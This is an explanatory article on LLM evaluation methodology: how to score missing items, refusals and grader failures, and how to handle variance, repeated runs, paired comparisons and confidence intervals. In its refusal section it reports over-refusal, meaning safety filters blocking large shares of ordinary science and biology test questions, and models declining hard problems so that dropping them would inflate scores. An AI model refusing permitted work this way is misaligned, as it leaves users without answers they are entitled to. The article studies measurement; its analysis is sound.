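SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, but OpenAI (2025) tested o3 and o4-mini on a fixed subset of 477 because the other 23 would not run on its infrastructure. A hypothetical model that solves 330 of the 477 would score 69.2% if the evaluator excludes the missing 23, and 66% if the evaluator counts them as failures.

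| Treatment of the 23 missing problems | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All count as wrong | 330/500 | 66.0% |
| All drop out | 330/477 | 69.2% |
| All count as right | 353/500 | 70.6% |

The first and last figures are the lowest and highest scores the model could have reached if all 500 problems had run. If a model gets $c$ of $N$ items right and $m$ items are missing, then

$$\frac{c}{N} \;\le\; \text{score on all } N \text{ items} \;\le\; \frac{c+m}{N}$$

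The range is always as wide as the missing share of the test, here 4.6 points. It holds whatever the missing items are like, so an evaluator can report it without knowing why they are missing. It does not include chance variation between runs.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* also lists 23 omitted problems and reports a score of 54.6% for GPT‑4.1. OpenAI published the lower bound too, which is 52.1% if the omitted problems count as zero. The upper bound would be 56.7% if they all counted as solved.

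Developers have left out different numbers of problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5's score is based on 477 problems and Claude Sonnet 3.7's on 489, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. Epoch uses 484. A gap of two or three points between scores from different developers could therefore come partly from the missing problems.

### When is it safe to drop items?

Dropping items gives the same score as assuming that the model would have solved them at the same rate as the rest. In the invented example, 69.2% of 23 is about 16, and 346 out of 500 is again 69.2%. If that assumption is wrong, the error is

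$$\text{error} = f\,(s - q)$$

where $f$ is the missing share of the test, $s$ is the score on the remaining items and $q$ is the score the model would have got on the missing ones. If the 23 problems were hard and the model would have solved only 20% of them, dropping them overstates its score by 2.3 points. If they were easy and it would have solved 90%, dropping them understates the score by 1 point.

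Epoch checked how much its own omission of 16 problems affects scores. It typically omitted problems because their tests needed network access or their software versions were incompatible. In the worst case, a model would solve all the other problems and none of the 16, which would change its score by 3.2 points. The real effect seems to be much smaller. At least one run on an earlier public leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16, and GPT-5 mini's score on that leaderboard changes by only 0.1 points when the 16 are removed.

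Epoch gives GPT-5 mini's score as 59.9% with all 500 problems and 59.8% with 484, but no whole number of correct answers in a single run gives either figure. The two are probably swapped, since 299 out of 500 is 59.8% and 290 out of 484 is 59.9%. If so, GPT-5 mini solved nine of the 16 dropped problems, or 56%. Dropping them barely changed its score because they were about as hard for it as the rest.

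These faults also existed before any model started work, so the evaluator could leave out the same problems for every model. Dropping items that go missing during a run is riskier, because the model may have helped cause the loss. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that some advanced GPT models often declined to return an answer on the hardest problems in *ProofGrid*, its set of proof tasks. Dropping such problems would give those models an easier test.

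Suppose two models each solve the same 70 of 100 items. The first answers every item and scores 70%. The second returns nothing on ten hard items that the first gets wrong. If the evaluation drops those ten items for the second model, it scores 70/90, or 77.8%. Comparing the models only on the 90 items that both answered removes this false advantage, because the first model also scores 77.8% on those. But in other cases, that comparison could hide a real difference on the hard items it leaves out.

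### A verdict, an error or no score

Under UK AISI's scoring policy for Inspect, how a failed item is recorded depends on what failed. If the tested model produced something wrong or unusable, the scorer returns a verdict, which counts in the denominator. If the scoring code breaks, Inspect records an error. If the scorer runs properly but cannot get a verdict, for example because the grading model's reply is unreadable, it returns an unscored result. By default, errors and unscored results don't count in the denominator.

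UK AISI's four-item example contains all three outcomes.

| Item | What happened | What Inspect records | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model answered correctly | Verdict, 1 | Yes |
| 2 | The model answered incorrectly | Verdict, 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Scoring failed | Error | No |
| 4 | The grading model's verdict was unreadable | Unscored result | No |

Suppose the evaluator lets a four-item run continue after an error, and two items never get a usable answer. If one of the other two is correct, accuracy on the answered items is 1/2. Accuracy on all four could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on whether the missing answers would have been correct.

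If item 3 had failed while the model was still working, grading the unfinished work as wrong would have lowered the accuracy to 1/3. Grading partial work requires something a program can test, such as edited code. It can also understate an agent's ability, because an agent interrupted by a server error might have solved the task in its remaining time.

A scorer can also return nothing. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* recommends this for items outside a scorer's scope, such as essay questions when the scorer only tests code. These items do not count as missing, because the scorer was never meant to score them.

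The policy treats the most common failures as follows.

| Failure | Whose output failed, under the policy | Default treatment | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the wrong format | The tested model's | Counts as 0 | The extraction rule may be too narrow |
| Empty response | The tested model's | Counts as 0 | The provider may have lost the text |
| Refusal that the scorer detects | The tested model's | Counts as 0 | A provider's filter may have blocked the question |
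| Unreadable grader verdict | The grader's | Drops out | Some kinds of response may confuse the grader more often |
| Unusable answer key | None, because the test is faulty | Error, drops out | The fault affects every model |

### Format errors, empty responses and failed graders

Counting a badly formatted answer as wrong is reasonable if the prompt asked for the format and the extraction rule accepts every answer in that format. A narrow rule can lower a model's score by many points. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond rose from about 46% to 54% when a second model, rather than a fixed text pattern, extracted the answers. GPT-4.1's score, 66.3%, changed by less than a point, so its lead over GPT-4o was about 12 points with the second model and would have been about 20 with the pattern. About 8 points of that larger lead would have come from how the two models wrote their answers.

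The cause of an empty response is harder to identify, because it can be a faulty service, as in Epoch AI's comparison of providers. A zero is a fair score for the model and provider together, but not necessarily for the model alone. Before recording a zero, the evaluator can send the same item to another provider or check whether the model used up its token limit on reasoning.

If the grader fails, the tested model's response is still in the log, so the evaluator can request a new verdict without rerunning the tested model. Inspect's built-in graders do not do this automatically. They make one grading request and record an unscored result if they cannot read the verdict.

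Artificial Analysis has a stricter rule for GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents. A grading model judges each criterion separately, and Artificial Analysis accepts a task's grading only when every criterion has a verdict. The test has 1,275 criteria and five attempts per task, so grading each tested model takes 6,375 verdicts. If one in a thousand were unreadable, about six would be missing.

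Dropping ungraded responses has the same risk as dropping unanswered questions. If a grader tends to fail on long, confused responses, the dropped responses will mostly be bad ones, and the score will be too high.

The evaluator's code can also turn a right answer into a zero. Inspect recognises standard values such as "C" for correct, as well as numbers and words such as "yes" and "true". If a custom scorer returns "pass" for a right answer and its author has not specified how to convert it, Inspect records a 0, and the final score doesn't show that the model was right.

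### Missing attempts that an average hides

Repeating each item can make missing attempts harder to see. Inspect normally averages the attempts at each item, leaving out unscored ones, before it counts the items without a score. In UK AISI's example, an item with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt gets a score of 1. The summary then reports one scored item and no unscored items.

The effect grows with the number of missing attempts. The following invented test has three items, each attempted five times, and the grader failed on four of the five attempts at item C.

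| Item | Right | Wrong | No verdict | Average of the scored attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

The average over the three items is 60%, and the summary shows no unscored items. But if all four missing attempts were wrong, the model got 5 of 15 right, or 33%. It would have got 60% only if all four were right. Pooling the 11 scored attempts gives 45%, which is less extreme but gives item C less weight than the others.

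Averaging also hides the difference between a wrong answer and no answer. Inspect has a separate label for items where the model gave nothing to grade, but by default it converts this label to 0 before calculating the score. The log keeps the original results for each attempt, so evaluators have to use it to count how many zeros were refusals or empty responses.

If a run uses several scorers and one finishes an item before another fails, Inspect keeps the first scorer's result and counts it in that scorer's total. Two measures from the same run may then cover different items and have different denominators.

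### How published rules differ

Artificial Analysis sends a request up to 30 times if the API fails. Staff review any question that fails all 30 times, and the company does not publish results affected by persistent API failures. Even if half of all requests failed at random, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be about one in a billion, so a question that reaches manual review almost certainly failed because of a lasting problem, such as a long outage or a provider that blocks it every time.

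Closed models are the one exception. If every available API blocks a question, the error may lower the model's score, though Artificial Analysis says the effect is not material.

Its individual tests add their own rules. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks with five attempts each, and the denominator is always 500, with errors and missing attempts counting as zero. Attempts without a score therefore stay in the total, which prevents the problem with item C above. AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 business software tasks, gives zero both for an error and for breaking a safety rule, so the total does not distinguish an agent that did damage from one whose attempt failed for technical reasons.

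*ProofGrid* removes problems from the denominator if they produced no response at all, for example because of a server error. It counts incomplete or badly formed responses as answers, after first trying to repair them or repeat the request.

| Rule | No response after retries | Unusable response |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, general | Manual review, and no publication if API failures affected the results | Depends on the test |
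| GDP.pdf | Counts as 0 | Graded like any other answer |
| AutomationBench-AA | Counts as 0 if the task ends in an error | Depends on the final state of the software |
| *ProofGrid* | Drops out | Counts as an answer if repair and repeats fail |

The *ProofGrid* rule works well for random server errors but badly when a model repeatedly fails to answer hard problems. The paper's confidence intervals do not correct for this problem, because they reflect only the number of problems in the denominator. The released files mark malformed and missing outputs, so other researchers can recalculate the scores under a different rule.

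Withholding an incomplete result, as Epoch also does on its public hub, avoids guessing about the missing items. But it leaves models with unreliable services, which are often the newest, out of the rankings. Reporting a result with its range, even a wide one, may be more useful than reporting no result.

### Is a refusal a wrong answer?

In June 2026, evaluators had to decide how to score Claude Fable 5, whose filters covered subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic describes the filters as smaller AI systems that check for restricted tasks and harmful output. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that a blocked API request ended in a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on a fallback, which sent the question to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

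Vals AI, a company that tests models, published scores both with the fallback and with every refusal counted as a failure.

| Treatment of refusals | Vals Index (overall) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answers instead | 75.14% | 93.18% (2nd place) |
| Refusals count as failures | 74.92% | 55.56% (94th place) |

The overall score hardly moved, but on GPQA Diamond, which consists of science questions, the gap was 37.6 points. This gap comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most the 44.4% that it did not answer correctly itself. Excluding the refusals would have raised its score to at least 89%. If it had tried every question, it could have scored anywhere from 55.6% to more than 93%, so the score that counts refusals as failures is weak evidence of how much science the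 model knows.

The argument for counting refusals as failures is that they are part of the product. A chemist who sends a question through the API and gets a refusal has no answer, however much the model knows. DeepLearning.AI argues that testing the model without its filters would score a version the public cannot use.

But filters may block a much larger share of test questions than of ordinary requests. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expected its filters to affect fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis saw the fallback on about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index, mainly science questions. Someone who uses the model to edit contracts therefore learns little from its refusal rate on GPQA Diamond, a science test.

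The argument against scoring refusals as wrong answers is that a refused question does not test the model's ability. If a filter blocks the prompt, the model never attempts it. The developer could also adjust the filter later, changing the score without changing the model. An evaluator looking for dangerous knowledge would be seriously mistaken to treat refusals as evidence that the model lacks it, since someone might find a way round the filter.

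Refusal rates also depend on the harness. LatchBio found that Claude Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the tasks in SpatialBench-Verified, a biology test, in the Pi harness but only 16.8% in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on all the tests outside biosecurity. A refusal rate from one harness may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another.

Dropping refusals is risky too, because filters do not block questions at random. LatchBio noticed that Fable 5.1 did not refuse genomic tasks that required no interpretation, such as counting differences from a reference sequence. The remaining tasks may therefore need less judgement than the full test.

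An evaluator can check whether dropping items inflates a model's score by looking at how other models do on the remaining items. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it had done without the fallback. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of those tasks and 24.0% of the whole test. They were therefore about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the full set, so dropping the others did not obviously inflate Fable 5's score.

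Using a fallback model gives every question an answer, but the score then reflects the work of two models. Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5 this way, and in September 2026 it reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output tokens in its tests of Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A better fallback model could raise the score even if the main model stayed the same. The switch can also be easy to miss. Claude Code recorded it in a separate log event, so a harness that read only the answer text would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

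Some tests measure refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers. The index gives more weight to the first share, but without the second, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. In such a test, refusing a harmful request is a correct response, and removing refusals from the denominator would remove the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

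### Recognising a refusal

Any rule about refusals depends on detecting them, and the most reliable sign is the stop reason in the API's reply. Anthropic's API gives the same stop reason whether a filter blocked the response or the model itself refused, but a category field shows which filter was responsible. According to UK AISI, Inspect reports this information under the stop reason "content_filter", with categories such as "cyber" and "bio". The category can be blank, so it does not always explain the block.

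Some harnesses search the response for typical phrases instead. NVIDIA's *Scoring*, the documentation for a set of evaluation tools, describes a failure analysis that labels a response as a refusal if it contains "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and as a format error if it contains text but no answer the software can extract. The following invented responses to the planet question, whose correct answer is B, show how these rules can go wrong.

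| Response | Likely label | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot see how it could be Jupiter. Answer: C" | Refusal | Gave a wrong answer |
| "I'm sorry, I misread the options. Answer: D" | Refusal | Gave a wrong answer |
| "That isn't something I can help with." | Format error | Refused |
| "I can't assist with this request." | Format error | Refused |

The labels don't affect the score as long as all failures count as zero. They do affect it if the evaluator uses them to decide which items to drop. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 items right, and five of its wrong answers contain "I'm sorry". Dropping those five as refusals raises the score to 70/95, or 73.7%, even though the model didn't refuse any items. Because NVIDIA's analysis covers only failures, this kind of mistake can raise a score but never lower it.

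Searching error messages for keywords can also misidentify service errors. NVIDIA's rules label an error as a rate limit if its message contains "429" or "rate". Applied literally, the rule would also match "failed to generate a response", because "generate" ends in "rate".

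## How many runs are needed, and how should the spread be reported?

Even a run with no missing answers gives only an estimate, because the score would have been different if the model had sampled other tokens or the test had contained other questions. Repeating the run reduces the uncertainty from token sampling but not from the choice of questions, so the number of runs worth doing depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

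### Two parts of the variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. It is convenient here because variances from independent sources add up. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two such parts. For a test of $n$ items and $K$ runs,

$$\text{variance of the average score} = \frac{B + W/K}{n}$$

$B$ is the variance between items, which is large if the model finds some items much harder than others. $W$ is the variance within items, which comes from chance in the responses and equals the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of success on an item. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the average score over endless repetitions, each with new items and new responses.

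Suppose a model takes a test with 198 items, as GPQA Diamond has. On every run it gets the same 63% of items right and the same 13% wrong, and it has an even chance on each of the other 24%. Its average score is 75%. Only the even-chance items contribute to $W$, which is 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06. With right-or-wrong scoring, $B$ and $W$ always add up to the average times one minus the average, which here is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so $B$ is 0.1275.

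| Runs | Standard error for these 198 items | Standard error for questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 4 | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 16 | 0.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.5 points |

The middle column shows how much a score would vary if the same items were run again, so it leaves out $B$. A single run is typically 1.7 points from the model's long-run average on these items, and two single runs will be within 4.8 points of each other about 95% of the time. The last column shows the error in estimating how good the model is at questions of this kind. Going from one run to 16 cuts the error in the middle column by three quarters, but the error in the last column by only a sixth. The same distinction applies to comparisons between models.

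An evaluator checking whether a provider's server matches a reference server, or whether a software update changed a score, needs only the first kind of error, because both sides of the comparison use the same items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where the goal is to know those questions. Most claims about a model's ability go beyond the test's items and require the second kind. The formula treats the items as random draws from a larger population, which is an idealisation because test authors rarely choose items that way.

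A common mistake is to treat all the responses as independent. Sixteen runs of 198 items produce 3,168 responses, for which the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.8 points. That is twice the right figure for the same items and less than a third of the right figure for similar ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real results from 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. For the typical model, the interval that assumed independence was about twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

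### Estimating the two parts

A single run is enough to estimate $B + W$, and therefore the standard error for similar questions, but not to separate the two. With two or more runs, the evaluator can use

$$W \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i) \qquad\qquad B \approx s^2 - \frac{W}{K}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of correct attempts at item $i$ and $s^2$ is the variance of those shares across items.

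Measuring chance in the responses item by item uses more information than taking the standard deviation of the runs' total scores. In Wang's example of five runs on 100 items, each with an even chance of a correct answer, the error in the variance estimated from the totals is typically about 22 times as large as the error in the item-by-item estimate. However, the item-by-item method assumes that chance affects each item separately. An outage or a faulty tool that lowers the score of one whole run shows up only in the totals, so both estimates are worth calculating.

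### How much precision repeats can add

The maximum benefit of repetition for a single model's score depends on the ratio of $W$ to $B$. In the example, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for similar questions by 18%. Zhou and colleagues calculated this limit for each of their models and found a median of 14% and a maximum of 23%. The limits were low because about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs.

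Those results are for one set of problems at a temperature of 0.3, and extra runs may reduce the variance more on other tests. Miller works out a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, which makes $W$ twice as large as $B$. Two runs per item then cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. With more runs the reduction approaches two thirds, which would narrow the interval by 42%.

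New items reduce both parts of the variance, so if items were free, the best plan would be to run each one once. Good items are expensive, though. Zhou and colleagues derive the most precise number of runs for a given budget:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B} \times \frac{\text{cost of one new item}}{\text{cost of one response}}}$$

If writing and checking an item costs as much as 100 responses, about seven runs are best in the 198-item example. On their own test, five runs would be best if a problem cost roughly as much as 70 to 90 responses. Misjudging the costs somewhat makes little difference. If problems cost a tenth of that, using five runs anyway would widen the interval by only 9%.

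*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for MMLU. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the recommended plan used all the available items first and then varied the prompt's wording. A plan with a single prompt stopped improving once it ran out of items.

### Comparing two models on the same items

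Repeats are more useful for comparing two models. If both take the same test, an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores, and much of that effect disappears when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, in which the evaluator calculates the difference on each item and then the standard error of those differences.

Suppose models A and B each answer the 198 items once. Model A alone gets 18 items right, model B alone gets 10 others right, and the two have the same result on the remaining 170. A leads by eight items, or 4.0 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is about √28 / 198, or 2.7 points. The lead is therefore only 1.5 standard errors, below the two or so that analysts usually look for, and could easily be chance.

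With repeated runs, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{D + W_A/K + W_B/K}{n}$$

where $D$ is the variance, across items, of the gap between the two models' chances of success. The more the models agree on which items are hard, the smaller $D$ is. The following table gives the standard error of the difference for two models with the same $B$ and $W$ as in the example.

| Comparison | 1 run each | 4 runs each | 16 runs each |
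|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 4.4 points | 3.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Paired, correlation of 0.5 between item difficulties | 3.5 points | 2.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Paired, correlation of 0.8 | 2.9 points | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |

Pairing removes most of the variation that comes from the choice of items, which repetition can't reduce, so averaging repeated runs can then remove a large share of what is left. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests and found that chance in the responses usually contributed more variation to the paired difference than the choice of items did. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models scoring around 50% would need to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to show a significant difference. Either pairing or averaging reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

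This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose limit of 14% to 23% applies to one model's score on new problems. But even with pairing and averaging, a small test can't always separate models with similar scores. With paired comparisons and five runs, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in Zhou and colleagues' ranking were still too close to separate.

Leaderboard readers often have only the total scores. Wang's rule of thumb for them is that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the single-run standard error of one model's score. In the 198-item example, this standard error is 3.1 points, so a gap of less than about 6 points between single runs would be inconclusive.

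### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that items are independent, but reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it changed by only 10%.

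In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the effect with mathematics problems made from templates, each of which produces many versions of a question with different names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws of problems, compared with 9.2 points for 100 problems from only ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were hardly wider with ten templates, so they contained the true score only about half the time.

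Under the standard formula, groups of $m$ items multiply the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. With ρ = 0.74 and ten problems per template, the factor is 2.8. Several attempts at one item are also a group, so pooling them as independent answers makes the interval for new questions too narrow.

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, but tasks from the same project are much less alike. Forty tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random.

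### Miller's case against temperature zero

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove $W$ instead of repeating runs, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, the model's chance of answering correctly at a temperature of 1 is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the answer it favoured before, so every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below 50% becomes 0%.

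| | Between items (B) | Within items (W) | Total for one run | Total for unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Temperature 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The variance that was within items is now between items, where repetition can't reduce it, and the lowest variance the evaluator can reach has tripled. The table also shows a limit to the argument, since an evaluator who can do only one run loses no precision in this example. The total variance is 1/4 either way.

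The average can change too. In Miller's second example, the chances of success are spread evenly between one third and 1, so the average at a temperature of 1 is 67%. At temperature zero, the chances for three quarters of the questions round up to 1, and the average becomes 75%.

Results from real models largely match the first example. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what programs do, Wang found that most of the variation in paired differences came from chance in the responses at a temperature of 0.8, but from the choice of items at 0.2. The total variation was about the same at both temperatures.

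Miller recommends averaging repeated responses at the normal temperature. For questions with a one-token answer, the evaluator can instead score the probability the model gives the correct token, which removes $W$ without changing the model's behaviour. This doesn't work if the model reasons before answering or the API hides the probabilities.

### The case for repeatable outputs

Evaluators use temperature zero so that others can reproduce their results. Repeatable outputs also make faults in a harness easier to find, because any change in the response must come from a change in the set-up. Didenko and colleagues considered Miller's objection but still ran their main test at temperature zero. Their test, GYROval, measures cultural values with 224 scenarios in which neither option is wrong, so they cared about how models rank rather than accuracy.

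They responded to the objection by rerunning 11 of their 20 models at the temperature each developer recommends, and the models' order stayed largely the same. They concede that the main scores were still measured at temperature zero and carry whatever bias that introduces.

They also asked each model every question at least 30 times, but the answers at temperature zero hardly varied, so most of the repeats added little. Treating those answers as independent would have made the error bars about 5.5 times too narrow, so they analysed one average per scenario. Judging by their own review of earlier work, they would have done better to spend the money on swapping the order of the options, which they kept fixed. In one experiment they cite, GPT-4 agreed with the reference judgements 62.5% of the time with three repeats in varied order and 60.9% with six repeats in a fixed order, at the same cost.

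Miller's objection is strongest when an evaluator wants a precise estimate of how a model performs in ordinary use. Repeatability matters more for debugging, but temperature zero makes runs repeatable only if the serving is deterministic, and Bjarnason and colleagues found no sign that it reduced the spread for coding agents. An evaluator who controls the server can instead keep the normal temperature and fix the random seed. Wang points out that, of the common ways to reduce this noise, only averaging and fixing the seed leave the expected score unchanged.

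### Small tests and the normal curve

Evaluators usually turn a standard error into a 95% confidence interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many tests are too small for this method. In the paper's simulations of 100-item tests, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

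They recommend two alternatives for a single run: the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, and a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian calculation starts with every possible accuracy equally likely and updates these probabilities with each result. After $c$ correct answers out of $n$, the probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters $1 + c$ and $1 + n - c$, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

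| Result | Normal curve | Wilson or Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 20 out of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 out of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 75 out of 100 | 67% to 83% | 66% to 82% |

Intervals based on the normal curve work badly near 0% and 100%, where they can include impossible accuracies or have zero width. For a score of 75 out of 100, the choice of method matters much less than reporting an interval. Miller's formulas were meant for tests with many questions, so the main disagreement with Bowyer and colleagues is over how many questions are enough. Bowyer and colleagues argue that nobody can know this in advance, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large tests.

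That is convincing for one score on independent items. But for small tests with grouped items or paired models, only Bayesian methods built for those structures were reliable in the simulations, and they take more work. The simulations slightly favoured the Bayesian methods by drawing the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the methods assume. With other distributions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as intervals based on the normal curve.

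Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, extend the Bayesian approach to repeated runs. They update a separate belief for each item and combine these beliefs into one score with an interval. This score always ranks models in the same order as a plain average, but it is pulled towards 50%. A score of 75% on a single run becomes 58%, so the plain average is the better number to publish. The interval covers only chance variation in responses to the given items, so it doesn't apply to new ones.

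Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models 80 times each on four mathematics tests and checked how many runs it took for the models' ranking to settle. The average was about 27 runs on one test and 44 on another. They also advise evaluators not to declare a winner if two models' intervals overlap. This rule is cautious because, when two models have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 3.9 standard errors, but a direct test of the difference needs only 2.8.

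### Detecting a two-point gain

A power calculation tells the evaluator before the test how large it has to be. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Miller's formula for a paired comparison, with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{D + W_A/K + W_B/K}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the false-alarm risk and the power. For a 2-point gain, $\delta$ is 0.02. With $W$ = 0.06 for both models and the same $B$ as before, one run each and a correlation of 0.8, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.051 + 0.06 + 0.06) / 0.0004, or about 3,360 items.

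| Correlation between item difficulties | 1 run each | 4 runs each | 16 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,860 items | 3,090 items | 2,650 items |
| 0.8 | 3,360 items | 1,590 items | 1,150 items |
| 0.95 | 2,600 items | 840 items | 400 items |

Two versions of the same model might have a correlation near 0.95, in which case repeated runs can replace most of the items. But even in that row, 198 items are too few, no matter how many times they are run. At a correlation of 0.8, a 198-item test can reliably detect a gain of at least 8.2 points with one run each, or at least 4.8 points with 16.

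A 2-point gain on the same 198 items is much easier to detect. $D$ drops out of the formula, and 12 runs of each model are enough. For a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified with the 1.5-point standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues typically measured, nine runs of each version would be enough. The evaluator could then say that the new version does better on those 500 tasks, which is a narrower claim than saying it is better at fixing software.

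### Spending repeats where they matter

Running every item the same number of times is simple but often wasteful. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from UK AISI that stops testing an item, or a whole test, once the Bayesian interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chooses. Pilditch tried it on nine tests of about 200 items with ten planned runs each, including GPQA Diamond, with a target of a 97% interval less than 5 points wide. The tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and no score changed by more than 2.2 points.

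Those savings arise partly because the later runs added little information. In the 198-item example, a 97% interval for similar questions would still be 11 points wide after unlimited runs, so a 5-point target would be impossible to meet. The tool therefore has a second rule, which stops testing when more data no longer narrows the interval. The tool is also more conservative when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because even a few successes can matter a great deal in a safety test.

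*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes running every item a few times, then giving most of the remaining budget to the items whose results varied most. The best number of attempts is proportional to an item's standard deviation, so an item with a 50% chance of success should get five attempts for every three given to an item with a 90% chance. However, the first few runs can miss an item's variation. If an item with a 90% chance is run twice, the results match 82% of the time, and the procedure would then treat the item as having no variation and never return to it.

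Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, avoid this problem by choosing the repeats at random before seeing any results. To estimate a model's score on 880 programming tasks over five planned runs each, using 1,100 responses instead of 4,400, they ran every task once and a random 220 twice. If the two runs of a task rarely disagree, the unseen runs probably wouldn't change the score much, so the interval can be narrower. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the interval was narrower than with 1,100 randomly chosen responses, typically by 31%. The method applies to a fixed set of tasks, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about scores on new tasks.

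### What evaluators do now

The number of repeats in published tests ranges from one to about 100. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of data science tasks, repeats each prompt about 100 times to see the full range of a model's behaviour. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and on its set of AIME problems, and eight times on the hardest problems in MATH. It uses each API's default temperature.

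Artificial Analysis runs each test one to five times, with more runs for most of its smaller tests. The table lists the tests in its main index that have a percentage score. The last two columns give the largest possible standard errors for those numbers of items and runs, which occur when scores are around 50%.

| Test | Items | Runs | Largest error, same items | Largest error, similar items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
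| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 1 | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 2.5 points | 4.4 points |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | 2.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | 3.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 3.6 points | 6.2 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 5 | 3.5 points | 7.9 points |

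Running the small tests several times keeps their scores reasonably repeatable, but a 40-item test still gives only a rough estimate of how a model would do on similar questions. Artificial Analysis sets the temperature to zero for non-reasoning models and to 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value for a reasoning model, so Miller's objection applies only to the non-reasoning models.

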